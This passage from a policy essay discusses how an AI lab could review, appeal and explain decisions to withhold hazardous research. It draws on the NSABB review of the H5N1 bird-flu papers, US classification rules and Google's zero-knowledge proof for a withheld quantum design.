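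The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board, which could only give advice, recommended in December 2011 publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes that vote as unanimous. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government was also working on a secure way to give the details to people who legitimately needed them.

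In February the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting, and they then revised both papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30. It read the new drafts, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts and security officials. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

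NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the board's standard, which favours publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or unless the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. The majority thought the revised papers passed because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and because knowing about the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The six dissenters read the same draft of Fouchier's paper and concluded that his viruses seemed to be both. They also doubted that the data would help surveillance soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently.

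If the board had required unanimity to release a severe hazard, it would have recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper and withholding Fouchier's methods.

The authors' chance to explain themselves seems to have mattered. Kawaoka thought the board changed its mind because it better understood what the work meant for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Board member Ken Berns gave a less encouraging reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said withholding the details was unworkable because there was no good international system for sending them to the people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

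That had nothing to do with how dangerous the papers were. If a panel can't arrange a restricted release, it may choose full publication because refusing would also do harm. A lab that plans to share hazardous findings with selected readers should therefore choose those readers and sign agreements with them before it has a paper to send.

Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper, criticised the meeting in a letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) quotes his claim that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". (Osterholm directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could copy the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He also called the security briefing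 useless.

Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda beforehand and hadn't commented, and that many board members had found the briefing thorough. She added that the board had been asked to judge revised papers in light of new data, not to reconsider its first decision.

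An outsider can't judge a classified briefing, and nothing public shows that officials planned the result. But NIH had funded the research and also organised the meeting to judge it. Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, later proposed replacing the board with an independent commission that would set its own agenda. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, would also limit the funding agency's part in the discussion, because it has a stake in publicising research it paid for. At a lab, the director who paid for a project shouldn't choose the experts who advise the panel on it. A conflict of interest can lead a company to publish a paper, though people usually worry that it will lead the company to block one.

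Patterson's distinction is useful for a lab that allows only one appeal. The panel can reasonably reconsider a paper that has new data or a rewritten method. If the only change is three softened sentences, the panel would be judging the same paper again, with another chance of making a mistake.

The US government accepted the board's new advice in April. The Dutch government had been using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*), but both papers were published by the end of June. There is no public record of anyone using either paper to cause harm. That doesn't prove the majority right, since a rare disaster can be a real risk for many years without happening.

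### Giving reasons without spreading the hazard

A written objection to a paper can itself be dangerous. A comment such as "Step 4 is what makes this work" helps the author, but it would also help someone who had stolen the draft and didn't know which step mattered.

The US rules on classified information handle this fairly well. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials who classify something must be able to identify or describe the damage its release could cause. They must mark which parts of a document are secret and give a short reason, which they can leave out if it would reveal another secret. If only a small part of a document is secret, they should put that part in a separate annex where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. The order also lets people challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel, but that right doesn't extend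 to prepublication review, which has its own appeals.

A lab could write up each hazard decision in three versions. Suppose a paper shows that a few hours of extra training on public data causes a model to help with nerve agents.

The full reasons stay in a restricted file for reviewers the company has vetted and cleared to read hazardous material. The file might record, for example, that the method also worked on two models from other companies. The appeal panel members need to read the file, so the company should clear several specialists in each field in advance. If it clears only the people who do first reviews, nobody else can hear an appeal.

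The authors get objections tied to passages, which they read on a secure system and not by email:

*Section 4, the table of training examples, and page 7, third paragraph: hazard. Remove both. Keep the cost, the success rate and the finding that the safeguard fails.*

The public gets a summary with no technical detail:

*Hazard ground. The panel upheld cuts to the method, 3–0. The conclusions will appear. Next review: March 2028.*

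The government's appeals panel already publishes something similar. A 2026 notice on ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page identifies one document that stayed secret as a 1963 telegram and gives human intelligence as the reason, which tells readers what kind of secret it is without revealing the contents. If disclosing that a lab's paper exists would reveal too much, the lab can combine several summaries, as it would with its yearly figures.

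Public summaries also protect reviewers by giving them an agreed account they can quote. Ehrlich writes that secrecy around the bird-flu reviews led to leaks and false reports that damaged the board's credibility, and that members couldn't correct the reports without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

When the full reasons for a block depend on another team's secret work, the company can ask a cleared specialist who took no part in the decision to read the file and argue the authors' side. British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates this way. This is a poor substitute for letting the authors answer, because the specialist can't ask them about the secret part, but the panel at least hears someone challenge the secret reasons.

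Authors may also be able to prove a result without publishing the method. In March 2026, Google researchers announced a more efficient design for a quantum computer program that could break the cryptography protecting many cryptocurrencies. They withheld the design and, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, published a zero-knowledge proof instead, which lets others check a claim without seeing the details behind it.

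The technique has limits. About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's proof software to forge a proof that it had an even better design (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Zero-knowledge proofs are also best suited to claims that a computer can check exactly, such as the size of a program. For a finding like the one about nerve agents, it would be simpler to have a cleared outsider repeat the experiment and publicly confirm the result.

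### When "hazard" covers another motive

A manager who wants to suppress an embarrassing paper will be more tempted to call it hazardous because hazards bring extra secrecy and a stricter standard. Colleagues will also hesitate to argue with someone who mentions bioweapons.

The US classification order forbids officials to keep information secret to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A lab should adopt the same rule for when it blocks papers as hazardous. The rule does little by itself, because a manager can give a different reason, so the panel also needs ways to tell whether a claimed hazard is real.

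One way to judge whether an objection is about safety is to look at what the reviewer wants to remove. Hazardous details are usually in the methods, while embarrassing findings are usually in the conclusions. In its first advice on bird flu, the biosecurity board recommended removing the methods and keeping the alarming conclusion. If a reviewer wants to delete the sentence saying the company's safeguard fails, but doesn't mind the table of training examples, the objection probably isn't about safety. There are exceptions, because just knowing something is possible can help people do it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction, and at first he told no one. A reviewer who thinks a conclusion is dangerous in this way should have to say so and explain who would act on it.

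The panel can also ask what else the company has done about the danger. If the company believes that a set of prompts could help someone make a poison, it should be fixing the model and warning other developers whose models have the same flaw. A lab could automatically open a safety case, with a named engineer and a due date, whenever it blocks a paper as hazardous. Real hazards would then get fixed, and a manager who blocked a paper only to avoid bad publicity would have created a record that the product is dangerous.

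These tests don't help much with a paper whose only danger is that it would speed up AI development, because the hazard and commercial grounds for blocking it are then the same. If the harm would come entirely from competitors building better models, the panel should treat the block as commercial and give it an expiry date, unless an independent specialist identifies another danger. This rule will occasionally be wrong, but without it a lab could call nearly all of its trade secrets hazards.

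Some misuse of hazard blocks shows up only across many papers. Suppose a lab cites hazards to block 8 of 20 papers about flaws in its own models, but only 2 of 20 similar papers about other companies' models. The difference may be innocent, since staff know more about their own models and can find worse flaws in them. Someone outside the safety and communications teams should still read the files on all ten blocked papers.

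Real hazards can also fade quickly. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that by June 2026 others had reproduced and improved on Google's withheld design. Google may still have been right to withhold it in March, because two months' warning helps people who need to replace their cryptography. But once others had published the same method, a lab would need a new reason to keep blocking a paper.

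A dangerous paper may also lack the hazard label. An executive who wants headlines for an impressive biology result has a motive to call it safe, and its authors won't appeal a decision that lets them publish. Safety reviewers should therefore have the same right as authors to ask the panel for a second decision before the paper is published. In the invented example, only an appeal by safety reviewers could have stopped the dangerous paper that the first review approved.
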